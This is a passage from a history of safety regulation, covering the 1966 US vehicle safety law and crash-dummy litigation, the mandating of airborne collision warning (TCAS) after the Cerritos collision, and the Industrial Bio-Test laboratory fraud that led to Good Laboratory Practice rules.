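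GM was facing more than a hundred lawsuits over the Corvair and later said it had wanted to know whether Nader had a stake in them. But its detectives also followed him and questioned his acquaintances about his politics and sex life, often pretending to be checking his background for an employer. In February 1966, the day after Nader testified to Ribicoff's subcommittee, guards told two of the detectives to leave a Senate office building. Morton Mintz, who had written the front-page story about Frances Kelsey in 1962, reported in the *Washington Post* that someone was following Nader.

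GM admitted on March 9 that it had ordered an investigation of Nader. Because he had testified before the Senate, the company was now accused of harassing a witness. On March 22 its president, James Roche, apologized to Nader in front of the subcommittee and television cameras. Nader sued for invasion of privacy and later settled for $425,000.

Bunch and Kubacki write that the publicity focused public concern on vehicle safety and that Congress soon noticed. President Johnson had already sent Congress a traffic safety bill on March 2, a week before GM's admission. It would have given carmakers two years to produce adequate voluntary standards before the government could impose its own. Congress instead ordered the government to set binding standards and gave it a deadline for the first ones. The Senate passed its bill by 76 votes to 0 in June, the House voted 371 to 0 in August, and Johnson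 signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9.

Congress would probably have passed a weaker law even if General Motors had not hired detectives to investigate Nader. It is harder to say how much the scandal strengthened the law, since the hearings had already embarrassed the industry and road deaths were still rising. The unanimous votes suggest that by the summer of 1966 few members of Congress wanted to be seen defending the carmakers.

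### Twenty standards in less than five months

The Act created an agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970. Haddon was its first head. Each standard had to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". Standards would set the performance a car had to achieve, and companies could choose how to design for it. The carmakers' trade association had asked Congress to tie the pace of new standards to the industry's pace of innovation, but a House committee refused.

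Robert Carter, an agency official, explained in a 1972 letter that the Act required the agency's first standards to follow existing ones as far as possible. The agency invited proposals on October 8, 1966, and issued twenty standards on January 31, 1967. Most applied to cars built from the start of 1968.

The agency borrowed in some detail from existing standards, mainly the GSA's purchasing specifications and the recommended practices of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a professional body with many members in the industry. When a Nebraska lawyer asked about the first standards, Carter mentioned a single paragraph of the standard on padding inside the car and enclosed a copy of GSA Standard 515/3a. The number 515 came from Public Law 88-515, the 1964 purchasing law.

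The industry had also contributed research. Kahane writes that carmakers had generally improved their door locks, latches and hinges during the 1960s under industry standards, which later became part of a federal standard. Bunch and Kubacki report that companies did all the research behind the rule on steering columns and considered it a good standard.

Nader and other critics complained that the first standards were too weak and required little that carmakers were not already doing. The complaint had some merit. To meet a very short deadline, the agency had borrowed existing standards, many of which the industry had helped write and could already meet. Stricter standards would require methods that nobody had yet written down in a form suitable for law.

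### The crash dummy in court

The first standards included seat belts, but belts protect only the people who wear them. Early figures put lap belt use at about 20 to 30%, and combined lap and shoulder belt use at 1 to 5%. In July 1969 the agency therefore proposed to require "passive restraints", devices that work without any action by the occupant, which in practice meant air bags.

After several revisions, the rule, Standard 208, required full passive protection in every new car from August 15, 1975. Until then, companies could use other options, such as belts with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened them. To test a car, the company or the agency crashed it into a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour with dummies inside. The forces measured on the dummies had to stay below set limits. The standard also included side-impact and rollover tests.

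Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. They argued that the agency could require only technology that was already developed. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit rejected this argument. The judges reasoned that if the agency had to wait until carmakers chose to build a device, it would be in the same position as before the Act. The agency could not demand the impossible or put a company out of business, but it could require a company to spend more on safety research than it otherwise would.

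The court also accepted the agency's choice of air bags over belts. Belts worked extremely well when worn. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing both a lap belt and a shoulder belt died in a crash below 60 miles an hour. But the agency expected that even laws and reminder devices would not raise belt use above 60%, and the judges allowed it to consider this.

The carmakers won on the requirement that tests be "objective". The court held that an objective test must give identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions, and must rely on instrument readings, not on anyone's opinion. A company faced heavy penalties if its cars failed, so it needed to know that the agency's test would give the same result as its own.

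The dummy could not guarantee this. The agency had specified it by reference to SAE Recommended Practice J963, which left three important features too loosely defined:

- The neck could be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces measured on the head.
- Permitted variations in a test of the chest's stiffness meant that two acceptable dummies could give very different readings for chest deceleration.
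- There were no precise specifications for building the head, so the instrument inside it could record different forces in similar crashes.

Members of the SAE's own dummy subcommittee had warned about this in May 1971. They said the document described a research tool in general terms and people should use it only as a guide. The agency did not claim otherwise. It called the dummy the "best available" and promised better specifications later. Meanwhile, it offered to disregard a failed government test if the company had passed its own properly conducted test and the agency concluded that differences between the dummies explained the failure. The court called this assurance "illusory" because it depended on the agency's judgment.

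The judges concluded that the agency could require carmakers to invent a new safety device, but not to invent the instrument for testing it at the same time. They struck down the clause specifying the test dummy and ordered the agency to delay the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued adequate specifications. They also told it to reconsider how the rule would affect convertibles, since a car with a soft top could not pass the rollover test.

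Judge William Miller dissented from the ruling on the dummy. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", that the Act separated a safety standard from the method of checking it, and that the agency could ask the industry to help develop the test. He feared the decision would postpone a promising device indefinitely.

His fear was largely justified, though the dummy was not the main reason. In 1973 the agency adopted detailed specifications for a better dummy, based on a GM design. Passive restraints still did not become compulsory until the late 1980s, after several policy changes and further litigation.

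The case shows that the law can determine how well developed a method must be before regulators can use it. The FDA began rejecting poorly designed drug trials years before it defined a good one, because the 1962 law left the details to experts. The 1966 Act required a test that two laboratories could repeat with the same result, and a crash-test dummy good enough for research did not meet that requirement.

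### Estimating the lives saved

NHTSA began evaluating its standards in 1975. In its best-known estimate, Kahane calculated that car safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for more than half of these.

Kahane started with the agency's earlier evaluations, most of which compared death rates in cars built just before and just after a model received a new device. He then worked backward from real deaths. For example, if 381 belted drivers died in head-on collisions in late-1990s cars with air bags, about 510 would have died without the air bags, which cut the risk for belted drivers in such crashes by 25.3%. Belts cut the risk by 42%, so without them as well, 879 would have died. With the rigid steering columns of 1960 instead of energy-absorbing ones, the number would have risen to 1,000. The three devices together would therefore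 have saved 619 drivers.

He included a device only if an evaluation had found a statistically significant reduction in deaths, so the total leaves out the third brake light. It does include equipment that companies installed voluntarily or before a standard required it, so it does not measure the effect of the Act alone. The largest gain came between 1984 and 1988, when the estimated number of lives saved each year more than doubled. That gain depended on new state laws requiring people to wear the belts already in their cars, as well as on regulations on car design.

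Deaths per mile fell by 81% from 1960 to 2012. Kahane attributes only part of this to safer vehicles, estimating that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 was 56% safer for its occupants than the average one in 1960. Better roads, better medical care, less drunk driving and changes in who was driving together had a similar effect.

Newer official figures are higher. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019. It values the total benefits at $17.3 trillion, against costs of about $1 trillion.

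All these estimates come from the regulator, and Kahane openly assumed that people would have driven the same way without the new equipment. Sam Peltzman, the economist who criticized the 1962 drug amendments, challenged that assumption in 1975. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

Peltzman analyzed trends in national death figures together with economic and other factors. He argued that drivers accept some risk in return for benefits such as a faster journey, and so drive less carefully when their cars become safer. Under his argument, fewer occupants die but more pedestrians and other people outside the car do. Kahane's method could miss such an effect. A seat belt's measured effectiveness is a measure of how well it protects people in a crash, and cannot be used to tell whether belted drivers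 have more crashes or hit more pedestrians.

Other researchers tested the idea and mostly found that Peltzman had overstated it. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to several studies in which belts and federally required designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some change in behavior, but the devices' protective effect was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with better data and found little or no offset.

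Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, concluded that the offset was large enough to matter, though their estimates were imprecise. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offset but had used aggregate data. Such data cannot show directly how an individual driver responds to a safer car.

Peltzman was also writing very early. Kahane estimates that safety technology prevented only about 5% of potential occupant deaths in 1972, because many older cars were still on the road. An effect that small is easy to miss in national totals. Some drivers probably did take more risks in safer cars, so Kahane's total may be somewhat too high. But the later studies give little support to the claim that this risk-taking canceled out the whole benefit.

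### Whether Nader was right about the Corvair

In September 1970 Nader wrote to the Secretary of Transportation about GM's internal documents on the Corvair. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed the documents and in 1971 tested a 1963 Corvair in Texas alongside comparable cars, including a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen and a Renault. It published the results in *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972).

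Most cars of the period understeered in a fast turn, drifting toward the outside so that the driver had to steer more sharply. The early Corvair also understeered until the sideways force reached between 0.4 and 0.5 times the force of gravity, when it began to oversteer and turn more tightly than the driver intended. NHTSA thought that only very skilled drivers would attempt such a turn, and cited GM research showing that drivers avoiding an obstacle rarely went above 0.3. The agency concluded that the Corvair was no more likely to go out of control or roll over than some of its competitors.

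This finding has limits. The agency admitted that nobody had validated its tests or compared them with real driving, and its accident data were sparse. It refused a request for independent observers, although three outside engineers reviewed the work afterward. Even so, the investigation was serious, and its finding counted against the book's most famous accusation.

The finding came almost six years after the Act and did not affect the case for the first standards. Padded dashboards and stronger door locks protect people in any make of car, and the evidence for them came from crash research. GM had admitted investigating Nader, and the investigation did more than the Corvair to win votes in Congress. A mistaken accusation would have done more damage if the agency had based a rule on it.

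None of the first standards covered how a car handled in a turn, so they did not address the defect Nader alleged in the Corvair. NHTSA had still not issued a handling standard in 1972, because researchers disagreed about how to test handling. The closest later requirement was for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to lose its grip. All new American cars and light trucks had it by 2012.

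## The Cerritos collision and airborne collision warning, 1956–1993

American companies began serious work on airborne collision warning after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but for the next thirty years no airline had to carry such a device. In September 1978 an airliner and a small plane collided in clear weather over San Diego, killing 144 people, and no requirement followed. On August 31, 1986, another airliner and small plane collided in clear weather over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people. Less than three weeks later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it would require airlines to install the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and Congress wrote the requirement into law at the end of 1987.

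In 1978 nobody had a design that worked well in busy airspace without expensive equipment on the ground. By 1986 TCAS had a published performance standard, although no airline crew had yet used it on a scheduled flight.

### Why the early designs failed

In the 1950s, pilots flying in good weather avoided each other mostly by sight. Only 2 of the 20 centers that controlled flights between airports had radar in 1955, according to *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*, the first part of *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989). That report came from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions. A government study concluded in 1956 that only the general use of warning devices would substantially reduce the growing risk of collision. In June of that year, a midair collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people.

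According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) *Aircraft Accident Report* on Cerritos, companies such as McDonnell Douglas, Honeywell and RCA each produced a collision avoidance system between 1955 and 1965, but a system worked only if both aircraft carried identical equipment. An airline that bought one would have had no protection from a plane without it, and owners of small private planes had little reason to pay for a device that mainly benefited airliners.

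The FAA did not begin developing and testing such equipment itself until 1971, after congressional hearings. By 1975 it had evaluated three systems, known collectively as the Airborne Collision Avoidance System. They gave good protection in some airspace but had severe limitations in dense traffic, and they still needed dedicated equipment on every aircraft. Ground control was also improving, which made the airborne systems look less attractive.

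A better idea was to use the transponder, a radio device that automatically answers radar signals so that controllers can identify the aircraft. All airliners and military aircraft already carried one, as did most private planes. The beacon collision avoidance system, first demonstrated in 1974, picked up these replies. As soon as an airline installed it on an airliner, it protected that airliner from every aircraft with a working transponder. But the self-contained version caused too much radio interference in busy airspace, and fixing this required expensive ground equipment.

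Critics later accused the FAA of passing over devices that were ready. James Pope, who supported a system that did not depend on transponders, claimed that 770 people had died in preventable collisions while the FAA developed TCAS. The FAA replied that the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had investigated his allegations twice and found no basis for them. Requiring one of the early systems on airliners alone probably would not have prevented the collisions at San Diego or Cerritos, since the small planes would have needed matching units.

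### San Diego, 1978

On September 25, 1978, Pacific Southwest Airlines Flight 182, a Boeing 727, was approaching San Diego behind a Cessna on a training flight. Controllers told the airline crew about the Cessna. The crew reported seeing it and accepted responsibility for staying clear, but then lost sight of it and thought they had passed it. A computer warned the approach controller that the two flight paths were converging, but he did not act because he believed the crew could see the Cessna.

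The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to keep the Cessna in sight or tell controllers they had lost it. It also criticized procedures that let controllers rely on the pilots' eyesight when they could have used radar to keep the planes apart. The FAA's later account of both California collisions lists four recommendations that followed, all concerning air traffic control. The FAA was already extending radar service to major airports, and it declined to restrict the use of visual separation.

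None of the four asked for an airborne device, although the NTSB had been recommending one since 1969. The board may have thought that better control from the ground would solve the problem sooner. A mandate in 1978 would also have required a choice between systems that needed matching equipment and one that caused interference. Researchers had shown that the transponder-based method could work, which is the first step on the four-step scale, but it was not ready for airline service.

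### How TCAS works

In June 1981 the FAA's administrator, J. Lynn Helms, announced that the agency would concentrate on an improved version of the transponder-based system, which it called TCAS. It would support the research, build prototypes and develop national standards. Helms expected progress to be slow at first and then to speed up.

A TCAS unit sends out radio queries like those of a ground radar and receives replies from nearby transponders. The delay before a reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and repeated replies show how fast that distance is shrinking. Some transponders also report altitude. The computer uses these figures to estimate how many seconds remain before the two aircraft are closest.

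TCAS II, the version for airliners, first issues a traffic advisory, usually about 40 seconds before the closest approach, and shows the crew where the other aircraft is. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend or a warning not to. The resolution advisory comes about 25 seconds before a possible collision at altitudes between 2,500 and about 10,000 feet, 20 seconds before at lower altitudes, and 30 seconds before at higher ones.

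At a closing speed of 600 knots (nautical miles an hour), a traffic advisory 40 seconds before collision comes when two aircraft are about 6.7 nautical miles apart, and an instruction at 25 seconds comes at about 4.2 (600 × 25 ÷ 3,600). At a closing speed of 200 knots, the instruction would come at only 1.4 nautical miles. A warning set for one fixed distance would therefore come too late for aircraft closing quickly or unnecessarily alert those closing slowly.

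FAA guidance allowed a pilot 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognize the danger and get out of the way. Two planes closing at 600 knots cover about 2.1 nautical miles in that time. A pilot relying on eyesight would have to spot the other plane, which might look very small, from at least that far away. A pilot with TCAS could begin to climb or descend without having seen it.

TCAS II gives only vertical instructions because it cannot measure the direction to other aircraft very accurately. The minimum standard allowed an error of 15 degrees, and the computer does not use direction when choosing a maneuver. When both aircraft have TCAS II, their transponders exchange data so that one does not climb into the path of the other. A more advanced version, TCAS III, was supposed to add left and right turns.

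Engineers also had to keep hundreds of TCAS units from crowding the radio frequencies that controllers used. The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), the rule that made the device compulsory, explains that TCAS units adapt their transmissions to the number of aircraft nearby, and that together the units in an area may contribute no more than 2 percent interference. In a large simulation of the traffic expected in 1995, interference stayed within this limit. TCAS II could handle 24 aircraft with transponders within five nautical miles.

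RTCA, a joint government and industry committee, published the first performance standards for TCAS II in 1983, before the system had been properly tested in airline service. The only airline trial by then had used two Piedmont Airlines Boeing 727s, which carried a modified version of the older equipment from November 1981 into the spring of 1982. The crews could not see or use its output. The next airline trial did not begin until March 1987.

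In August 1984 a commuter airliner and a private plane collided near San Luis Obispo, California. The NTSB responded in 1985 by recommending that the FAA speed up the development and approval of TCAS and then require airlines to use it. By the time of the Cerritos collision, TCAS had a written standard, but the FAA had not drafted a rule requiring it.

### Cerritos and the FAA's change of policy

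Aeromexico Flight 498, a DC-9 with 64 people on board, was descending toward Los Angeles on August 31, 1986. A Piper with three people on board had taken off from Torrance about eleven minutes earlier. Its pilot strayed into the Los Angeles Terminal Control Area, busy airspace that aircraft needed a controller's permission to enter. The Piper hit the DC-9's tail at about 6,560 feet. Everyone on both planes died, as did 15 people on the ground. Visibility was 14 miles, but neither pilot had tried to avoid the other plane.

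The controller handling Flight 498 did not see the Piper on his radar display and gave no warning. The display had shown at least a small triangle for the Piper, but no altitude. He was dealing with a runway change and another small plane that had entered the area at the time. The NTSB also thought he might have unconsciously assumed that the Piper was above or below the restricted airspace, as planes without a displayed altitude usually were.

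This time the board gave the probable cause as the limitations of the air traffic control system. Cerritos was the first midair collision inside a Terminal Control Area, so it cast doubt on the remedy the board had recommended after San Diego. According to the FAA's later account, the collision convinced everyone concerned that "see and avoid" needed an additional backup, because it had happened despite the improvements in ground control.

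The FAA's administrator, Donald Engen, announced the new policy on September 19. Until then the agency had supported voluntary development by private industry. "We're going to force the issue," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners*. The FAA planned to propose a rule in 1987 and expected to make it final about two years later. The equipment would cost between $50,000 and $100,000 for each of about 3,000 aircraft. One official complained that no private company had taken the initiative to develop and sell a product. The airlines' association blamed technology and funding for the delay and warned that a mistaken instruction from TCAS could cause an accident.

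The following week a House subcommittee asked why the device had taken thirty years. Its chairman, James Oberstar of Minnesota, objected that it took "a midair tragedy and loss of life" to make safety officials act, the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Press for Air-Collision Alert Devices* reported. Herbert McClure of the GAO testified that engineers appeared to have solved the known technical problems and that only operational testing and certification remained, which would have been harder to argue after the San Diego collision.

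### What Congress added to the draft rule

A House bill and the FAA's draft rule advanced together in 1987. The Congressional Record's index for the *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Act* lists the first House remarks on the bill on March 10 and a committee report on August 7. The FAA issued its draft on August 21. The House passed the bill 405 to 4 in early November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Congress then put the requirement into a larger aviation law, which President Reagan signed on December 30 as *Public Law 100-223* (1987).

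Congress faced pressure from more than the Cerritos collision. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1987), sent to the FAA in July, the NTSB described three more midair collisions since the start of the year, which had killed 20 people in total. In the Act's findings, Congress cited the number of near midair collisions but did not mention Cerritos by name.

The FAA had proposed requirements for three sizes of passenger plane, but Congress required TCAS only on the largest. TCAS I, the cheaper version, shows nearby traffic but gives no instructions for avoiding it.

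| Passenger seats | FAA draft, August 1987 | Act, December 1987 | Final FAA rule, January 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 | TCAS II within 3 years of the rule taking effect | TCAS II within 48 months of the Act | TCAS II by December 30, 1991 |
| 20 to 30 | TCAS II within 4 years | No TCAS requirement | TCAS I by February 9, 1995 |
| 10 to 19 | TCAS I within 5 years | No TCAS requirement | TCAS I by February 9, 1995 |

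For the largest planes, the Act set a deadline only about six weeks earlier than the draft rule would have. The draft allowed three years, which would have ended in February 1992 because the final rule took effect on February 9, 1989.

The Act made that deadline much harder to postpone. Of the 70 organizations and individuals that sent the FAA comments, half expressed concern about the timetable. Twelve asked for four to seven years. Others wanted the agency to wait for the results of airline trials, and foreign airlines wanted it to wait for international standards, which they expected in late 1990. The FAA answered that the law did not permit later dates for planes with more than 30 seats. It had more freedom with smaller planes and relaxed the rule for them. Planes with 20 to 30 seats now needed only TCAS I, and operators of planes with 10 to 30 seats had six years to install it.

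The FAA's concessions on smaller planes suggest that, without the Act, the deadline for airliners would probably have slipped too. The agency might have resisted the larger airlines, though, because it had announced its policy so publicly.

Congress also required monthly progress reports and, within six months, a final rule on altitude-reporting transponders. It gave the FAA 18 months to certify TCAS II and airlines another 30 to install it. The FAA found the 18-month deadline extremely difficult because each manufacturer's design needed separate approval for each type of aircraft. It treated the two periods as a single limit of 48 months. The law also required that airlines be able to upgrade TCAS II to the standards of TCAS III, which did not yet exist. The OTA thought this requirement premature.

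The FAA later credited the Act with bringing TCAS into use almost ten years earlier than the 1981 plan. The draft rule already had nearly the same deadline, so most of that gain seems to have come from the FAA's change of policy in September 1986. It is harder to say how much the bill, which was already before the House, influenced the draft.

### What TCAS could have done at Cerritos

The FAA re-created the geometry of the collision to test what a TCAS unit on the DC-9 would have done. The unit produced a steady traffic advisory beginning 30 to 40 seconds before the closest approach, which an FAA manager testified would have been "like the best traffic alert you ever got in your life". It gave no instruction to climb or descend, because TCAS II requires the other aircraft's altitude to issue one and the Piper's transponder did not report it.

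The NTSB estimated that, with both pilots looking outside, the crew had a 30% chance of having spotted the Piper by 15 seconds before the collision. A TCAS alert showing the Piper's altitude, distance and direction would have raised this to 95%. Without the altitude, the chance would have been between 30% and 95%. The NTSB concluded that the accident "might not have occurred" if the DC-9 had carried TCAS. In its letter of July 1987, it said that TCAS on the DC-9 and an altitude-reporting transponder on the Piper would together have prevented the collision.

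Existing rules required altitude reporting inside the Los Angeles Terminal Control Area. The Piper's pilot almost certainly meant to stay outside it, so he had no reason to think the requirement applied to him. The FAA proposed a wider rule in June 1987, and the Act then set a deadline for it. The final rule, adopted in June 1988, required altitude-reporting transponders within 30 miles of a Terminal Control Area, around certain other airports and above 10,000 feet. Under that rule, the Piper would have needed such a transponder from takeoff at Torrance.

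The TCAS rule addresses the Cerritos collision well only in combination with the less famous transponder rule. Congress wrote in its findings that TCAS would succeed only to the degree that other aircraft reported their altitude. The transponder rule also let controllers tell whether a small plane was inside restricted airspace. The NTSB thought that an automatic warning on controllers' screens would probably have prevented the collision if the Piper had reported its altitude. It wanted warnings both in the cockpit and on controllers' screens, so that one could still work if the other failed.

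It also mattered that the rule covered foreign airlines, because the DC-9 whose loss had prompted it was Mexican. If the FAA had exempted foreign carriers until international standards were ready, as several had asked, the rule would not have applied to that aircraft.

TCAS might have been better suited to the San Diego collision than to the one at Cerritos. In San Diego, the approach controller told the airline crew the Cessna's altitude as it climbed, which suggests that the Cessna's transponder was reporting altitude. If so, TCAS could have shown the crew how to avoid the Cessna after they lost sight of it.

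### Faults after the mandate

Airline crews first used TCAS II on scheduled flights in March 1987, when Piedmont put a prototype on one Boeing 727. The pilots could follow its instructions only when they could see the other aircraft, but they found the system helpful for locating traffic. United Airlines tried a later version on two planes in 1988. In 2,066 flight hours, the system issued 933 traffic advisories and 68 instructions to maneuver, or about one instruction every 30 hours. United found that TCAS substantially improved safety but needed software changes to stop disruptive and unnecessary alerts.

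A software fault more serious than nuisance alerts left TCAS unable to work out a new escape if the other aircraft changed course after the system had issued an instruction. It displayed an "invalid" warning and left the crew without further guidance. Engineers corrected this in Change 6, a revision that let TCAS issue a second instruction and made it less likely to send a plane through the other's altitude. No airline had flown with Change 6 when the FAA published its final rule in January 1989, and engineers were already planning Change 7 to reduce unnecessary alerts.

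Congress asked for the OTA's study because of doubts about the timetable. The OTA found no fundamental flaw in TCAS II and thought it developed enough to justify a requirement. But trials on a few planes could not show how pilots and controllers would behave when thousands of aircraft had it. Most airlines did not plan to take delivery until 1991, so they might equip their whole fleets and then learn that every unit needed a major modification. The OTA therefore recommended putting TCAS II on 15 to 30% of the commercial fleet (about 600 to 1,200 aircraft) during 1990 and collecting data on its performance.

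Congress partly agreed, and in November 1989 it passed *Public Law 101-236* (1989), which ordered a one-year operational evaluation and let the FAA extend the installation deadline by up to two years, to the end of 1993. The original deadline had kept the airlines from delaying the rule but left too little time to learn from a partly equipped fleet.

The FAA continued to propose corrections after the deadline. *Airworthiness Directives; Allied Signal Commercial Avionics Systems CAS-81* (1996) proposed a safety directive for one manufacturer's TCAS units, and *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) Airborne Equipment, TCAS II* (1998) proposed a revised standard for TCAS II.

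The 1989 rule was based on passenger seats, so it also left out aircraft that carried only cargo. A collision with a cargo jet can be just as severe, and the FAA's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2001) proposed basing the requirement on weight and performance instead. Cargo carriers preferred a newer technology in which aircraft broadcast their own positions.

### Evidence that TCAS prevents collisions

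The FAA's later account credits airborne warning systems with preventing many midair collisions but gives no estimate. Aviation Today's *Product Focus* (2002) noted that no commercial aircraft had been in a midair collision since TCAS came into widespread use. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such collisions were already rare. The OTA counted only two involving large transports in American airspace in the fifteen years before its report. If TCAS had no effect, that rate would imply about one collision between the end of 1993 and early 2002, and roughly a one in three chance of none. Growing traffic would make the absence of collisions somewhat stronger evidence.

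The benefits of TCAS I are even harder to assess. The GAO reported in February 1988 that the FAA would not try to quantify them, because the system does not recommend a maneuver and so they depend entirely on the pilot's judgment.

TCAS II also depends on pilots following its instructions. During the rulemaking, a manufacturer argued that the system would be effective only if pilots were required to respond in a standard way. The FAA disagreed and left the decision to the pilot. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, although both had working TCAS units. The Russian crew had followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. TCAS has probably prevented some collisions, but they still happen, as one did over the Potomac River in 2025.

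## Faked toxicology data and Good Laboratory Practice, 1975–1983

Laws such as the 1962 drug amendments made companies support their products with studies, but regulators rarely looked at the records behind those studies. In 1975 and 1976, FDA inspectors found that laboratories had run some animal safety tests very badly and invented results in others. The worst case was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. The FDA responded with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules on how laboratories plan, record, check and archive safety studies outside human trials. It proposed the rules in November 1976, and they took effect on June 20, 1979.

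Congress held hearings but did not pass a new law, because the FDA decided that its existing powers were enough. The agency borrowed much of GLP from factory quality control and the practices of well-run laboratories.

### What happened at Industrial Bio-Test

Joseph Calandra founded Bio-Test in Northbrook, Illinois, in the early 1950s. The journalist Keith Schneider described its rise and collapse in two 1983 articles for an environmental group's magazine. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reproduced them in *Written communication from Sounding Board member* (2020). The laboratory performed about 22,000 toxicology studies for nearly every major American chemical and drug company and for federal agencies, including the FDA. It ran an estimated 35 to 40% of all toxicology tests done by private laboratories in the country. Business grew quickly after 1970, when the new Environmental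 Protection Agency (EPA) began asking for more studies before it would register a pesticide, and Bio-Test took on more work than it could handle.

The automatic watering system in one large animal room leaked so badly that staff called the room "the Swamp". Water stood four inches deep on the floor, and mice drowned in their feeding troughs. In one two-year study there, 80% of the animals died. Many bodies rotted before anyone could examine them. Elsewhere in the building, test animals escaped through bent cage wires and bred with wild rodents.

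Staff told a grand jury how managers had turned such studies into clean reports:

- **Naprosyn**, an arthritis drug made by Syntex. Bio-Test ended a 24-month rat study after 22 months without doing the final blood and urine tests. Philip Smith, who drafted the report, left those tables blank and refused to sign it. He testified that the finished report contained figures in the tables and his name on the signature page.
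- **Nemacur and Sencor**, two pesticides. Mice died in large numbers, and Paul Wright, who ran the rat toxicology section, ordered 1,000 replacements and told a technician to keep them out of the records. Too few mice survived in a comparison group that was supposed to eat a known carcinogen, so staff adapted results from another company's study, in which the carcinogen had been painted on the animals' skin.
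- **TCC**, an antibacterial chemical that Monsanto sold for deodorant soap. The pathologist Donovan Gordon found that it damaged rats' testicles. He testified that Calandra had him sign a report stating that decay had prevented a proper examination. Bio-Test sent out the report in May 1976 with a date of March 1974.

In 1973 Canadian officials became suspicious of the pesticide results and asked for the raw data on animal deaths. Smith spent most of the next four or five months inventing animal numbers to match the false death table. The Canadians and the EPA both accepted the result.

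Bio-Test's clients also played some part in this. Wright had come from Monsanto and returned there in 1972, while the TCC study was still running. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) quotes documents on PCBs, industrial chemicals that Monsanto also made. In 1975 a Monsanto manager objected to a draft that called one PCB "slightly tumorigenic", and Calandra agreed to write that it "does not appear to be carcinogenic". Both historians have been expert witnesses against Monsanto, but the documents they quote are the company's own internal records.

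### Searle, the Senate hearings and the discovery

The FDA's doubts about animal data began with another Illinois firm, the drugmaker G. D. Searle. In 1975 inspectors found serious faults in Searle's studies of several products, including the sweetener aspartame. Senator Edward Kennedy opened hearings that July, and officials testified that drug companies had submitted falsified research. The following January, EPA officials said they were finding similar research in their own files.

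Prosecutors in Chicago investigated Searle but failed to obtain an indictment in 1980, so no court decided whether the company had committed fraud. The FDA had suspended its approval of aspartame in 1975 and allowed the sweetener onto the market in 1981 after further reviews.

During the hearings Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, began spot checks of recent safety reports, including Bio-Test's Naprosyn study. None of the rats had developed cancer, which made him suspicious because some rats normally do in a two-year study. He visited Northbrook in April 1976 and found that rats listed as dead in one part of the records were listed as alive in another. A U.S. Senate hearing record contains the FDA's account of that inspection and its later proposal to withdraw approval of Naprosyn.

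Investigators said Bio-Test then began shredding data. The FDA could not issue subpoenas, so in 1977 it passed the case to the Justice Department, which seized 30,000 documents. In May 1981, a grand jury indicted Calandra, Wright and two other managers, Moreno Keplinger and James Plank.

The trial lasted six months. On October 21, 1983, a jury convicted Keplinger, Wright and Plank of charges that included making false statements to the government. The judge had declared a mistrial for Calandra, who needed heart surgery. An appeals court upheld the three convictions in 1985.

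Wright's lawyer told the jury that Bio-Test had worked like other laboratories of its time, and said, "There were no regulations." Several jurors said that Merrill Thompson, a lawyer whom Bio-Test's parent company had hired in 1976, changed their minds. Thompson had compared Bio-Test with the rest of the industry and decided he could not defend it. His testimony suggests that other laboratories already kept to better standards, though no law required them to.

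Most of the public learned the details only in late 1982 and 1983, when the grand jury testimony came out. By then the FDA's GLP rules had been in force for more than three years. The agency had acted after its own inspections and a series of Senate hearings, with much less public outcry than had followed thalidomide.

### How many studies were invalid

Regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden spent years auditing Bio-Test's work. Schneider reports that the EPA reviewed more than 2,000 key studies supporting 212 pesticides and judged fewer than 10% of them valid. Westgard, a company that trains laboratory staff, instead reports 867 audits by the FDA, of which 618 (71%) found the study invalid. The figures probably cover different groups of studies, but most studies in both were judged invalid.

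Auditors could declare a study invalid because of fraud, missing records or poor animal care. An invalid study did not mean that the product was dangerous, and Naprosyn, TCC, Nemacur and Sencor all stayed on the market after new tests. But Canada banned six pesticides tested by Bio-Test, and Sweden banned eight. In July 1983 the EPA threatened to withdraw 34 pesticides unless their makers supplied new data within 90 days. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people the bad data harmed, because regulators knew only that they had lost the evidence of safety.

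### The FDA, EPA and OECD rules

The FDA published its draft rules on November 19, 1976, seven months after Gross's first visit to Northbrook. It gave the public 120 days to comment and held hearings. That year it also set up a program to inspect toxicology laboratories, so inspectors could see how the industry worked before the rules became binding.

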